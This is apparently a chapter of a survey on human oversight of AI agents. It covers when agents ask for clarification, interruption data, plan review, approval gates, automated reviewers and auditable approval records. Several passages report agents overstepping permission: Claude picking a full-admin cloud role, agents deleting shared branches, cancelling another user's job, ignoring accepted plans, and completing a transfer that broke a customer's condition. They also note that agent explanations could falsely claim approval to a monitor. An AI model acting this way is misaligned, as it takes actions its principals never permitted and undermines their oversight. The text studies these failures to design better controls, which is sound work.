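Information about the goal lost its value fastest on MCP-Atlas. Receiving it 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as having it from the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. In one task, agents that did not know the required format produced JSON, a format for programs, instead of a table for a spreadsheet. Those that learned the format halfway through often had to discard three to five actions, and those that learned it at 90% had already finished. MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first action, or the second in the longest tasks. The steep early drop, from 0.78 to 0.50, is a difference of 5 out of 18 pairings.

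Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs, such as which database to use, stays useful until about halfway through a task. An agent depends less on being told this because it can often find the right source by exploring. But on MCP-Atlas, the benefit was 0.13 at 10% of the way through and only 0.03, or about one pairing in 28, at 50%. The benefit at 50% was clearer on SWE-Bench Pro, at 0.16.

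The researchers explain the decline with a bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

The value of information (VOI) is how much receiving a fact at time t improves success, and C(t) is the share of actions already taken that depend on that fact. Suppose a fact would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points at the start. If a quarter of the actions so far depended on a wrong guess about it, the fact can now raise the success rate by at most 30 points. Gulati and colleagues expected C(t) to rise quickly for facts about goals, which influence almost every later action, and more steadily for facts about inputs.

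The bound assumes that the agent cannot undo the actions that depended on the missing fact. This is true of a settled payment but seldom of a program file. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal 90% of the way through the task still improved success by 0.25, out of a possible 0.37. If the bound held, at most a third of the earlier actions could have depended on the goal, which is hard to believe. The agents probably rewrote the code. The definition of C is also a problem early in a task. If the agent's only action so far was based on a wrong guess, C is 1 and the answer should be worthless, even though nearly all the work remains. The bound would be more plausible if C were the share of the whole task that the agent can no longer redo.

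Late correction can also waste work, since an agent can eventually succeed after doing much of the task twice. On TheAgentCompany, the share of actions taken before the missing fact arrived that did not occur in fully informed runs rose from 0% when it arrived 10% of the way through the run to 21.7% when it arrived 90% of the way through. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. Some of these actions were useful exploration, so the amount of wasted work is probably smaller.

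Gulati and colleagues' results contradict the stronger claim in their abstract that, after the midpoint, any type of clarification makes performance worse than no clarification at all. Including the groups omitted from the table, they have 22 results for information that arrived at 70% or 90%. Agents did better than without the information in 12 of these, equally well in 4, and worse in 6. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents scored 0.68 when constraint information arrived at 90%, compared with 0.56 without it. However, some of the repairs there normally take a single action, so for those all five messages arrived at the same moment and "90%" was not really late.

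The six worse results are weak evidence of harm. For goals on MCP-Atlas, the difference between 0.39 and 0.40 is meaningless because the two figures come from slightly different sets of pairings. For inputs, the fall from 0.33 to 0.25 amounts to about two pairings in 28. A late correction can do damage, for instance if an agent makes rounding errors while converting a finished report to new units, but the experiment does not show that it usually does. A person who notices a mistake late should normally still report it.

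### When the agents asked

Gulati and colleagues also let three models choose when to ask, in 100 sessions each on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average at 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call these sessions unscripted, but they told the models that the task might be missing critical information and instructed them to ask for it. The models might have asked even less often without that hint.

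Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of the models asks at the best time, which for questions about goals is within the first 10% of the work. But that window comes mainly from results on MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, where the models were asking, providing goal information at the 10% point was no better than never providing it, so there is only weak evidence that earlier questions would have helped in these sessions. Asking more often was not associated with greater success either, since GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude 11%. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones are much better at noticing missing information on HiL-Bench.

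### Who stops the work in practice

Usage data show how often people correct agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is interactive sessions with Claude Code, including samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. The second is 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's public interface. These cover more kinds of work, but the researchers could not group them into sessions. For privacy reasons, they also could not read the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

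The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which gives a person little time to step in. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

The table gives the most common reasons for stopping.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
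| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In Claude Code, users interrupted about six times as often to provide missing context or corrections as to change their requirements. The experiments on users who change their minds therefore cover a fairly small share of these interruptions, although a correction can invalidate as much earlier work as a change in requirements.

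People with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step, also rose with experience, from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

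This is plausible, but other explanations also fit. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. With auto-approval on, they can no longer stop a bad action by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt instead. Some may have turned on auto-approval because they were tired of approving actions. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start than those who gave up after 20.

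Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. On the public interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement when there was none. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible.

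These results don't show whether the stops were well timed. A stop to clarify a vague request counts the same whether it comes before the first action or after forty minutes of wasted work. To judge the timing, researchers would need to know when the missing fact first mattered, how much work already depended on it, and what would have happened if the agent or the user had stopped the work earlier or not at all. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The Claude Code results also come almost entirely from programming, where people can test the output and often undo mistakes easily.

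*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had agreed to publish, shows a different result for who stops the work more often. In its Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. Both studies relied partly on language models to label the data, and they may not count the same events as a request for clarification. Developers who publish their sessions may also work differently from other users, so neither study settles who stops the work more often.

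Most corrections in SWE-chat came after the agent had finished its turn. Users objected to the result, corrected it or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined the harm such misunderstandings do, using 20,574 sessions that included an earlier release of the same dataset. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work. Where the conversation showed that the problem had been solved, the agent had needed an explicit objection in 91.5% of cases and had corrected itself in 3%. The 3% figure understates how often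 agents correct themselves, because the study counted a problem only if a developer complained about it. The data therefore mostly exclude mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone objected, as well as those that nobody noticed.

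## Reviewing an agent's plan before it acts

In plan review, the agent proposes its steps, and a person edits, accepts or rejects them before the agent carries them out. The clerk who meant Moreau Frères noticed the mistake only after the agent had emailed the wrong haulier. If the agent had listed its steps first, the clerk could have spotted the name "Moreau Transport" before the email went out.

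### From exploration to approval

Several coding agents have a plan mode for this purpose. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the agent first reads files and runs commands to learn how the program works, then writes a plan. In most sessions, the harness blocks any edit to the program until the user approves the plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work without routine permission requests, approve it but check each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it themselves.

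Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also ask clarifying questions before it writes the plan. OpenAI recommends planning first when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. xAI's *Plan Mode* gives similar advice for the company's own agent and suggests skipping the plan for renames and obvious fixes. The xAI agent can start planning on its own if a task looks ambiguous.

For the €14,800 invoice, suppose the agent reads the order and the clerk's remark that the extra €2,400 is agreed freight, payable only after delivery. It then proposes this plan:

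1. Check that nobody has already paid the invoice.
2. Look up the delivery record.
3. If the goods have arrived, schedule a payment of €14,800. If not, pay €12,400 now and hold the freight.
4. Email the supplier the payment date.

The clerk's remark was ambiguous, and the agent based the second half of step 3 on the wrong reading. The clerk changes that half to "If not, pay nothing yet" and accepts the plan.

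### A workflow for one case

The accepted plan resembles a small workflow, with ordered steps and a branch that depends on the delivery record. But it only has to cover one invoice, and the agent wrote it after reading the documents.

Workflows and agents differ mainly in what happens after approval. The designer's rule d fixes what a workflow does next, but an accepted plan is only text in the agent's context, so the model may skip, reorder or add steps.

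An agent should sometimes depart from the plan a clerk accepted. Suppose a firm ordered 50 chairs and the delivery record shows 40. A workflow that checks only whether a delivery exists would pay the full €14,800. An agent could notice the shortfall and ask the clerk. It could also decide by itself to pay for 40 chairs, which may be sensible but is not what the clerk accepted.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents follow plans in 21,120 attempts to repair software. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, and test the change. This plan was part of the agent's general instructions, so no person had reviewed it for the particular fault.

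The researchers scored each run on three measures. Coverage is the share of planned phases that occurred. Order is the largest share of phases that first occurred in the planned sequence relative to one another. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent does kinds of work that are not in the plan. The overall score is

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Suppose the invoice agent carries out all four steps but schedules the payment before looking up the delivery record. Three of the four steps are still in sequence, so its order score is 0.75 and its compliance score is 0.91. An agent that emails the supplier just before scheduling the payment also gets 0.91 for compliance, although this matters much less than breaking the clerk's only condition, as the first agent did. A high compliance score therefore does not show that an agent followed the important parts of a plan.

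The four models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems. When the researchers moved that test after the code change, Devstral-small still tended to write it first. All four models repaired more faults with the standard plan than without one, and repeating the plan every five steps raised success further.

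Agents could do worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. This was partly a technical failure, because DeepSeek-R1 began producing malformed commands when the plan changed. But GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also did clearly worse when the plan left out the test that reproduces the fault. Even with the full plan, in a few cases an agent failed to repair a fault that it repaired without a plan, because the plan led it to write a faulty test and then keep changing the code to pass it. A person who approves a poor plan may therefore make the agent perform worse than it would have with no plan.

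### How often people accept plans

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence from ordinary work. It describes HULA, a GPT-4-based system that the software company Atlassian introduced to its own engineers in 2024. HULA read the description of a programming task, listed the files to change and wrote a plan for each file. Before HULA wrote any code, the engineer could edit the list and the plan or ask for a new plan. The table shows what happened to the tasks over two months.

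| Stage | Tasks | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced one | 527 | 79% |
| The engineer approved it | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| The engineer submitted the code to colleagues for review | 95 | 25% |
| The code became part of the product | 56 | 59% |

The 82% includes plans that engineers corrected before approving, so the share that was right as written may be lower. The researchers counted anyone who went no further as having dropped out, so the other 18% are not all rejections.

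Approval was a weak sign of success, since only 56 of the 433 approved plans (13%) led to code that the company used. Many of the failures may have come from the code rather than the plan, but the plans had problems too. In a survey of 109 engineers who had completed the process at least once, only 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task. In a separate test on 369 finished tasks, HULA worked without human help and identified on average only 30% of the files that needed changing. Engineers probably approved some doubtful plans to see the code, since they could still discard it.

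According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users rejected 39% of the plans presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, but a large gap could arise even if users paid equal attention to both.

A plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough for a reviewer to reject it. If the reviewer has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each decision, the chance of rejecting a plan with 16 decisions is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%.

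Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to comment on it. The only rejection option in Claude Code's plan prompt is "No, keep planning", which a user might choose just to request one more test. If users eventually accepted every plan, a 39% rejection rate would mean an average of 0.64 revisions per accepted plan (0.39 ÷ 0.61), which would be an ordinary amount of editing.

Plans and permission requests also differ in content. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands. People tend to ask for plans when a task is difficult or unclear, so more of the plans may be wrong. A plan may also be easier to judge, because it describes the intended result in ordinary language, while a permission request may show only a technical command. HULA's figures can't settle the matter, since its engineers could revise a plan without rejecting it.

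A better test would plant errors in both plans and permission requests and count how many of the errors people catch. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers did this only for dangerous commands.

### Trust in plausible plans

The main objection to plan review is that a flawed plan can look right, and a person who has read and approved it may trust the agent more than they would have without a plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards, planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. The plans for three of the tasks were flawed, and the rest were good.

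Participants fell into four groups, depending on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could step in during execution. For each plan, they said whether they trusted that carrying it out could produce a correct outcome. The table's trust figures come from the two groups that could not edit the plan, and its last column comes from the group that could neither edit nor step in.

| Task | Original plan's quality (1–5) | Trusted the original plan | Average quality after editing | Correct result without human involvement |
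|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 84% | 2.3–2.4 | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | 3 | 84% | 2.9 | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 94% | 2.7–2.9 | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 4.3–4.8 | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 86% | 4.6–4.8 | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 4.6–4.7 | 6% |

On average, participants trusted flawed plans as often as good ones, at 87% for both. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

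The measure is somewhat unfair to the participants, though. They judged whether a plan could lead to a correct outcome, but the researchers scored their answers against the quality of the plan. The flawed credit card plan led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was reasonable. The good plan for Japan almost always failed, because the agent tended to pick an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out. The currency plan was faulty because one step contained two transactions, and the software could perform only one action per step. A tutorial explained this rule, but the plan would look fine to anyone who had forgotten it.

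Editing slightly improved the currency plan but made all three good plans worse. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 89–95% without editing to 75–82% with it. Stepping in during execution helped more consistently, though the gain was significant only for the trip, where the share of correct results rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. At that stage, participants could see the itinerary the agent had chosen, but they could not change the plan, even to add a missing step.

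### Making the assumptions visible

A list of steps does not show which steps rest on guesses. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) describe a system that tries to fix this for coding agents. They designed it after interviews in which several developers admitted to skimming plans.

In Waypoint, a plan starts with what the task includes and excludes, which sources the agent inspected, and which it could not reach. The agent must then list the assumptions that matter and label each by its support. The same labels could apply to the invoice.

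| Support for the assumption | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| Evidence the agent has seen | The order is for €12,400, according to the firm's records |
| A named outside source | The extra €2,400 is agreed freight, according to the clerk |
| A check the agent will make later | The goods have arrived, which the agent will confirm in the delivery record |
| None | The delivery condition covers only the freight. If this is wrong, the firm pays €12,400 too early |

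If an assumption has no support, the agent has to state what happens if it is false. The clerk could then go straight to the fourth row instead of looking for the problem in step 3. The agent also explains any unusual decision, lists the alternatives it rejected, and can flag high stakes, such as an effect on security. Technical detail that only the agent needs stays collapsed.

Each phase of the plan ends with criteria for judging whether it is done. Some include a test the agent can run. The agent may not mark the others as complete, because they need a person's judgement. The reviewer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, and add or remove criteria. Clicking "Send back" returns all of this to the agent, which writes a new version. The agent may begin work only when the reviewer clicks "Accept plan".

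Felder and colleagues compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Sixteen participants, mostly developers, each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with an ordinary plan mode. The first was a recoverable trash folder and the second a way to reorder lists by hand. Review and revision averaged 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without, including the time the agents spent revising. There were 21 revision rounds with each, but participants made more separate points with Waypoint.

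| What the participant's point concerned | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| A question about the plan | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| The plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| The agent's way of working | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of a passage | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **83** | **54** |

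With Waypoint, participants therefore spent more of their effort on the substance of the plan. They also felt more in control (4.13 against 3.25 on a five-point scale) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan by itself (3.88 against 3.38). But they did not do significantly better on a quiz about the program and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, misplaced trust would also produce greater confidence without a measurable gain in understanding. The researchers did not plant any errors in the plans, so the study cannot show whether Waypoint helps people find them.

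After the sessions, agents carried out all 32 accepted plans without human help. Every result passed all the tests of the required behaviour, and so did 16 results that agents produced without a plan. The tests did not cover the visible interface, and one agent passed them despite leaving out the planned web and mobile changes.

The agents fulfilled 31 of the 33 requests that participants added to plans in Waypoint, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary plan modes. One participant asked for a 30-day trash period with a countdown, and the finished software had both. Another wanted the agent to check the result against every requirement at the end, but the agent never did, even though the check was in the accepted plan. The models were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents still departed from accepted plans in 2026.

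The plan review may explain little of the better result with Waypoint. Waypoint's instructions also required the agent to record evidence for each criterion during the work, and six of the seven unfulfilled requests under the ordinary plan modes concerned tests, final checks or delivery in stages. The kinds of request also differed between the two groups. Felder and colleagues say their results apply to the whole package, not to any single feature.

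If a mistake would cause an hour of rework and the person is busy throughout the review, the extra ten minutes of review save time overall only if they lower the chance of the mistake by more than about 16 percentage points. A reduction that large is more likely for a large feature than a small repair, and 14 of the 16 participants said that Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes.

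The agent also can't label an assumption it hasn't identified. Waypoint has the agent reread its finished draft for hidden assumptions, but the same model may miss them again. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, agents seldom noticed missing restrictions, so a plan might not list the assumption that the agent may read everyone's profile. The statement of what the agent did and did not inspect can help, because a clerk may know of a source that the agent never mentions.

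### New consent when the plan changes

Even a careful review covers only the plan as it was at the time. If the agent later finds that only 40 of the 50 chairs have arrived, the clerk's approval does not cover any payment for a partial delivery. Felder and colleagues therefore recommend that software request approval again when an accepted plan's scope, assumptions or supporting evidence changes. They did not test this, because nobody could intervene while the agents carried out the plans.

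Asking the user to approve a revised plan matters most in long tasks. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes plans as "living documents", which a user can check before a long run. Very similar instructions have allowed Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. If the agent keeps revising such a plan while the user is away, the finished work may follow the current plan but not the one the user checked.

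Joint planning avoids this problem by keeping the person involved. In *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a system for scientific researchers, the user and the agent write a plan in a shared document and carry it out together. They can divide the steps between them, and the user can look at intermediate results and change the remaining steps. Participants in He and colleagues' study could not do this when they discovered a missing step. But joint planning requires the user to stay available, which defeats the purpose of delegating a seven-hour task.

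A firm that wants the agent to work unsupervised has to decide which changes to the plan need new consent. If the agent asked about every change, it would interrupt people constantly, because agents often reorder or add harmless steps. The firm could instead use Zhai and colleagues' classes and require new consent only if the changed step is compensable or irreversible. The invoice agent could then look up the delivery record twice or read an extra email without asking, but it would need consent to pay a different amount or write to a different supplier.

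The agent may not notice that it has departed from the approved plan, so the harness should check the agent's actions against the plan where it can. When the clerk accepts the plan, the harness could store the approved supplier, amount and delivery condition as data. If the agent then tried to pay €14,800 for a delivery of 40 chairs that did not meet the condition, the harness would hold the payment and show the clerk the accepted condition and the delivery record.

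## Approval gates in workflows and in agents

An approval gate blocks a particular action until someone permits it. A gate usually covers one action, such as a payment, email or deletion, just before it happens, whereas accepting a plan approves many steps in advance. Workflows and agents both have gates, but these differ in four ways, even if the buttons look the same.

| | Workflow gate | Agent's gate |
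|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The process reaches a step that the designer chose | The agent proposes an action of a certain class |
| What the reviewer sees | The form designed for that step | The proposed action, plus any evidence the harness adds |
| What an approval permits | The next step on the diagram | One action, or a whole class if the reviewer allows it |
| What follows a refusal | The rejection branch | Whatever the model chooses next, within limits set by the harness |

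### Spending limits and the four-eyes rule

Many workflow gates depend on a spending limit. Microsoft's *Purchase requisition workflow* describes a worker who requests posters and T-shirts for a marketing campaign. If the cost exceeds the worker's own limit, the request can go to the worker's manager. The head of Marketing then reviews both items, while the head of Sales reviews only the posters, because Sales pays for part of them. If the T-shirts cost more than a department head may approve, that item also goes to the group manager. Each limit belongs to a person or role, and the designer defines all these routes before anyone submits a request.

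The four-eyes rule requires two people to agree independently before an action goes ahead. In a common form, one employee prepares a cheque and another countersigns it. The rule protects against fraud and honest mistakes. OASIS's *WS-BPEL Extension for People (BPEL4People) Specification Version 1.1* (2010), a standard for including people in automated processes, includes this separation of duties among the interactions designers can model. The engine can enforce it by making whoever did the first task an excluded owner of the second.

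The benefit depends on the two people judging independently. If they do, and each misses 10% of faulty invoices, only 1% get past both. If the second person just trusts the first, 10% still get through.

An agent makes it easy to break the four-eyes rule by accident. Suppose a clerk tells the agent to pay the €14,800 invoice and then approves the payment it prepares. The clerk has both started and approved the payment, because the agent was acting on the clerk's instructions and does not count as the second person. If a firm wants the rule to apply, the harness has to send the approval request to somebody other than the person who set the task.

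### Which actions need a gate

Because an agent's steps aren't known in advance, an approval gate has to apply to a class of action, such as every use of the payment tool, rather than to a particular step in the sequence. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval during the run in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined.

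*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the harness uses rules to block certain actions outright, then to allow low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. The rules classify actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. If the classes are too coarse, the gate stops safe actions, but overly fine classes leave the firm with a long list of rules to maintain.

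*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several triggers in one rule:

ask a person if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

Here p is the estimated chance that the action succeeds, τ is the lowest acceptable chance, and B is the amount the agent may spend alone. If B is €10,000, the €14,800 payment needs approval even if p is 0.99. A €12 courier bill is below B but also needs approval, because nobody can undo a payment once it has settled.

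Some triggers depend instead on what an action can affect. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex must request approval to edit files outside its permitted folders or to make network connections that its settings block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's automated reviewer has rules about effects on other people and, by default, blocks changes to shared resources or to jobs the agent did not create.

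Each kind of trigger can misfire on the invoice:

| Trigger | The firm's rule | A harmless action it stops | A harmful action it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Ask before anything that nobody can undo | Paying a €12 courier bill | Scheduling the €14,800 for Friday, before delivery. The firm could cancel it until then, but nobody knows that it should |
| Scope | Ask before using anything outside the accounts system | Reading the delivery record in the warehouse's system | Paying the whole invoice before delivery, which needs only the accounts system |
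| Cost | Ask before spending more than €10,000 | Paying the €14,800 after the goods have arrived | Paying the €2,400 freight before they arrive |
| Effects on others | Ask before emailing outsiders or changing another team's records | Telling the supplier the agreed payment date | Making a payment that leaves too little in the account for wages |

If any one of the four triggers is enough to stop an action, the gate lets fewer harmful actions through but also stops more harmless ones. If each trigger independently stops 5% of harmless actions, together they stop 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴).

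Even all four general triggers together would miss a €2,400 freight payment scheduled before delivery, because it is small, cancellable, internal to the accounts system and involves no email. The clerk required that the freight be paid only after delivery, and none of the triggers checks for that. The firm needs a specific rule that checks the delivery record, much like one a workflow designer would write.

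A gate can also respond to a pattern that no single action reveals. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software that coordinates several agents can request a review when agents behave unusually or costs accumulate. This could catch the wages problem if the software tracks the total of pending payments.

### What the reviewer sees

The designer of a workflow gate knows which decision the reviewer will face and can put the relevant facts on the form. An agent may request approval for a payment to a new supplier or a command nobody expected. The harness can always show the reviewer the proposed action, but "pay €14,800 to supplier 2093" does not indicate whether the goods have arrived.

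The agent could explain why the payment is right, but the explanation may be persuasive and wrong. Anthropic faced this problem when it designed auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of a person. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because these might justify a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. Anthropic also removed the tools' results, since these can contain hostile instructions. The reviewing model therefore cannot check whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up.

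OpenAI's automated reviewer, by contrast, sees the relevant tool results and can look up missing facts itself. A person approving the invoice would also need to see tool results, because the delivery date is one of them. The harness could fetch the invoice, the order and the delivery record directly from the firm's systems and show the agent's explanation separately.

The harness can specify what evidence the reviewer sees for a class of actions, just as it specifies which classes trigger a review. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a program's files runs, Anthropic shows its reviewing model the current state of those files.

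### What an approval permits

In a workflow, a person usually approves a step whose effects the designer knew. An agent's user may be able to permit a whole class of actions, for instance by marking a tool as always approved. Wang and colleagues warn that "always allow" options quietly widen what the agent can do, and that current systems have no principled way to narrow it again.

People also give a kind of permission when they set a task, but permission for a goal does not cover every means of reaching it. Anthropic reports an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. That role would have let its holder read the bills, but also change or delete almost anything in the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Anthropic does not explain why Claude chose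 that role.

An action is within a person's consent only if

effects of the action ⊆ effects the person has permitted

The sign "⊆" means that everything on the left is also on the right. In the billing case, the right side contains only "can read the bills", while the left side contains that and much more, so the relation does not hold even though the intended effect is on the left.

It can be hard to tell what belongs on the right-hand side. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague.

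Anthropic's reviewing model therefore treats whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applying this rule to every small choice would be unworkable, but most harmless actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, never reach the model. Consent is still difficult for the model to judge. In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

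Agents respect limits much better when a person states them. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models as customer service agents in a simulated shop. In one experiment, a person refused an action while something in the conversation favoured it, such as an urgent delivery, an earlier and broader approval, or a business goal that still needed the action. The agents carried out none of the 72 refused actions and completed the other work they were allowed to do. However, the 72 runs came from only six situations, and the final instruction was always explicit, so they are weak evidence about requests like the one for billing access, where nobody had forbidden the broader role. Huang and colleagues' agents seldom asked about restrictions that their instructions left out.

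An approval can also become outdated before the agent acts on it. In another test, Deng and colleagues used Agno, a framework for building agents, and a simulated bank. A customer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, but another payment reduced the balance before the agent resumed. With each of the three models, the transfer still went ahead in all four such cases and broke the condition. When customers withdrew an approved transfer and approved a different one instead, Agno carried out the old transfer before the agent had processed the new message. The approval and the conversation were separate data, so a change in the conversation did not update the approval.

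### Recording the approval and the action together

These failures can happen because software often stores an approval apart from the action it permits. A log entry that records a manager's approval of a payment does not show which version of the payment the manager saw, what evidence was available or which rules applied. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all of this in one transaction and checking the record immediately before an irreversible action.

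They designed it for actions such as merging code and publishing translations, but it could handle the €14,800 invoice as follows:

1. A program called the transaction manager opens a transaction. It fixes the version of the firm's approval rules that applies and the current state of the ledger, a record to which software can only add entries.
2. The software gathers the evidence that the rules require, such as the invoice, the order and the delivery record, and stores an exact copy.
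3. The manager reads the evidence and approves, edits or rejects the payment. A new ledger entry links the decision to the evidence, the payment, the rules and the manager's identity.
4. Another program, the commit adapter, checks the entry and makes the payment. Only the adapter holds the bank credentials.

The adapter pays only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | For the invoice |
|---|---|
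| The steps taken include the required approval | A manager has approved, if the rules require a manager for this kind of payment |
| The rules and the ledger state match | The manager decided under the rules and ledger state fixed at the start |
| The action is the one approved | The amount and the supplier are the same as in the approved version, including any edits |
| Any reused or automatic decision is valid | An earlier approval covers the same circumstances and the manager's authority is still valid, or an automatic rule's own checks have passed |

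If these programs work correctly, the design guarantees that every such payment is covered by a valid decision about recorded evidence. It also lets an auditor reconstruct what the manager saw. It does not guarantee that the decision was right or that the payment arrives. If the bank's system fails after the approval is recorded, the adapter retries with a code that identifies the payment. The bank has to recognise that code to avoid paying twice.

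The first condition requires a plan that the software has checked beforehand. An agent can explore freely, but the steps that lead to the payment must match the plan and include the approval. This in effect gives the agent a workflow gate for its irreversible actions.

The conditions also do not establish that the evidence is current, so the payment tool still has to check that the invoice is unpaid. A condition like the bank reserve needs a similar check.

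Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design, but not a working approval system. They first generated 999 artificial plans, some of which lacked an approval, had the wrong kind, or had one on only some paths. The software accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This shows that the path check works for three known kinds of fault in plans without loops, but not that the whole system would withstand an attempt to bypass it.

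They then reconstructed 271,035 past decisions from public records. In all 252,386 cases where the reviewed material was available, the software reproduced it exactly. They also estimated how many reviews a firm could skip by reusing earlier decisions on matching material, with or without extra rules for low-risk cases. Disagreement means the software's decision differed from the one a person had made.

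| Decisions | Number | Skipped by reuse | Disagreement among those | Skipped by reuse and rules | Disagreement among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to code written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | about 4% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | about 32% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | about 38% | 72.0% | about 38% |

The rule for translations let short passages skip human review if they came from a low-risk source and passed automatic checks of terminology and structure. It accounted for 8.2 percentage points of the skipped reviews, and in about 63% of those a person had made a different decision. Some reviewers had improved clumsy sentences or changed the word order, which the automatic checks did not cover. The ledger made it possible to trace the extra disagreement to this rule, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call unsafe.

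Disagreement was high even when the software considered the material identical. People may have been inconsistent, or the comparison may have left out something that mattered. For example, two invoices with the same supplier, amount and text may be separate monthly bills or one bill sent twice. Reusing the first approval for a duplicate bill could make the firm pay twice, so the comparison has to include whether the firm has already paid.

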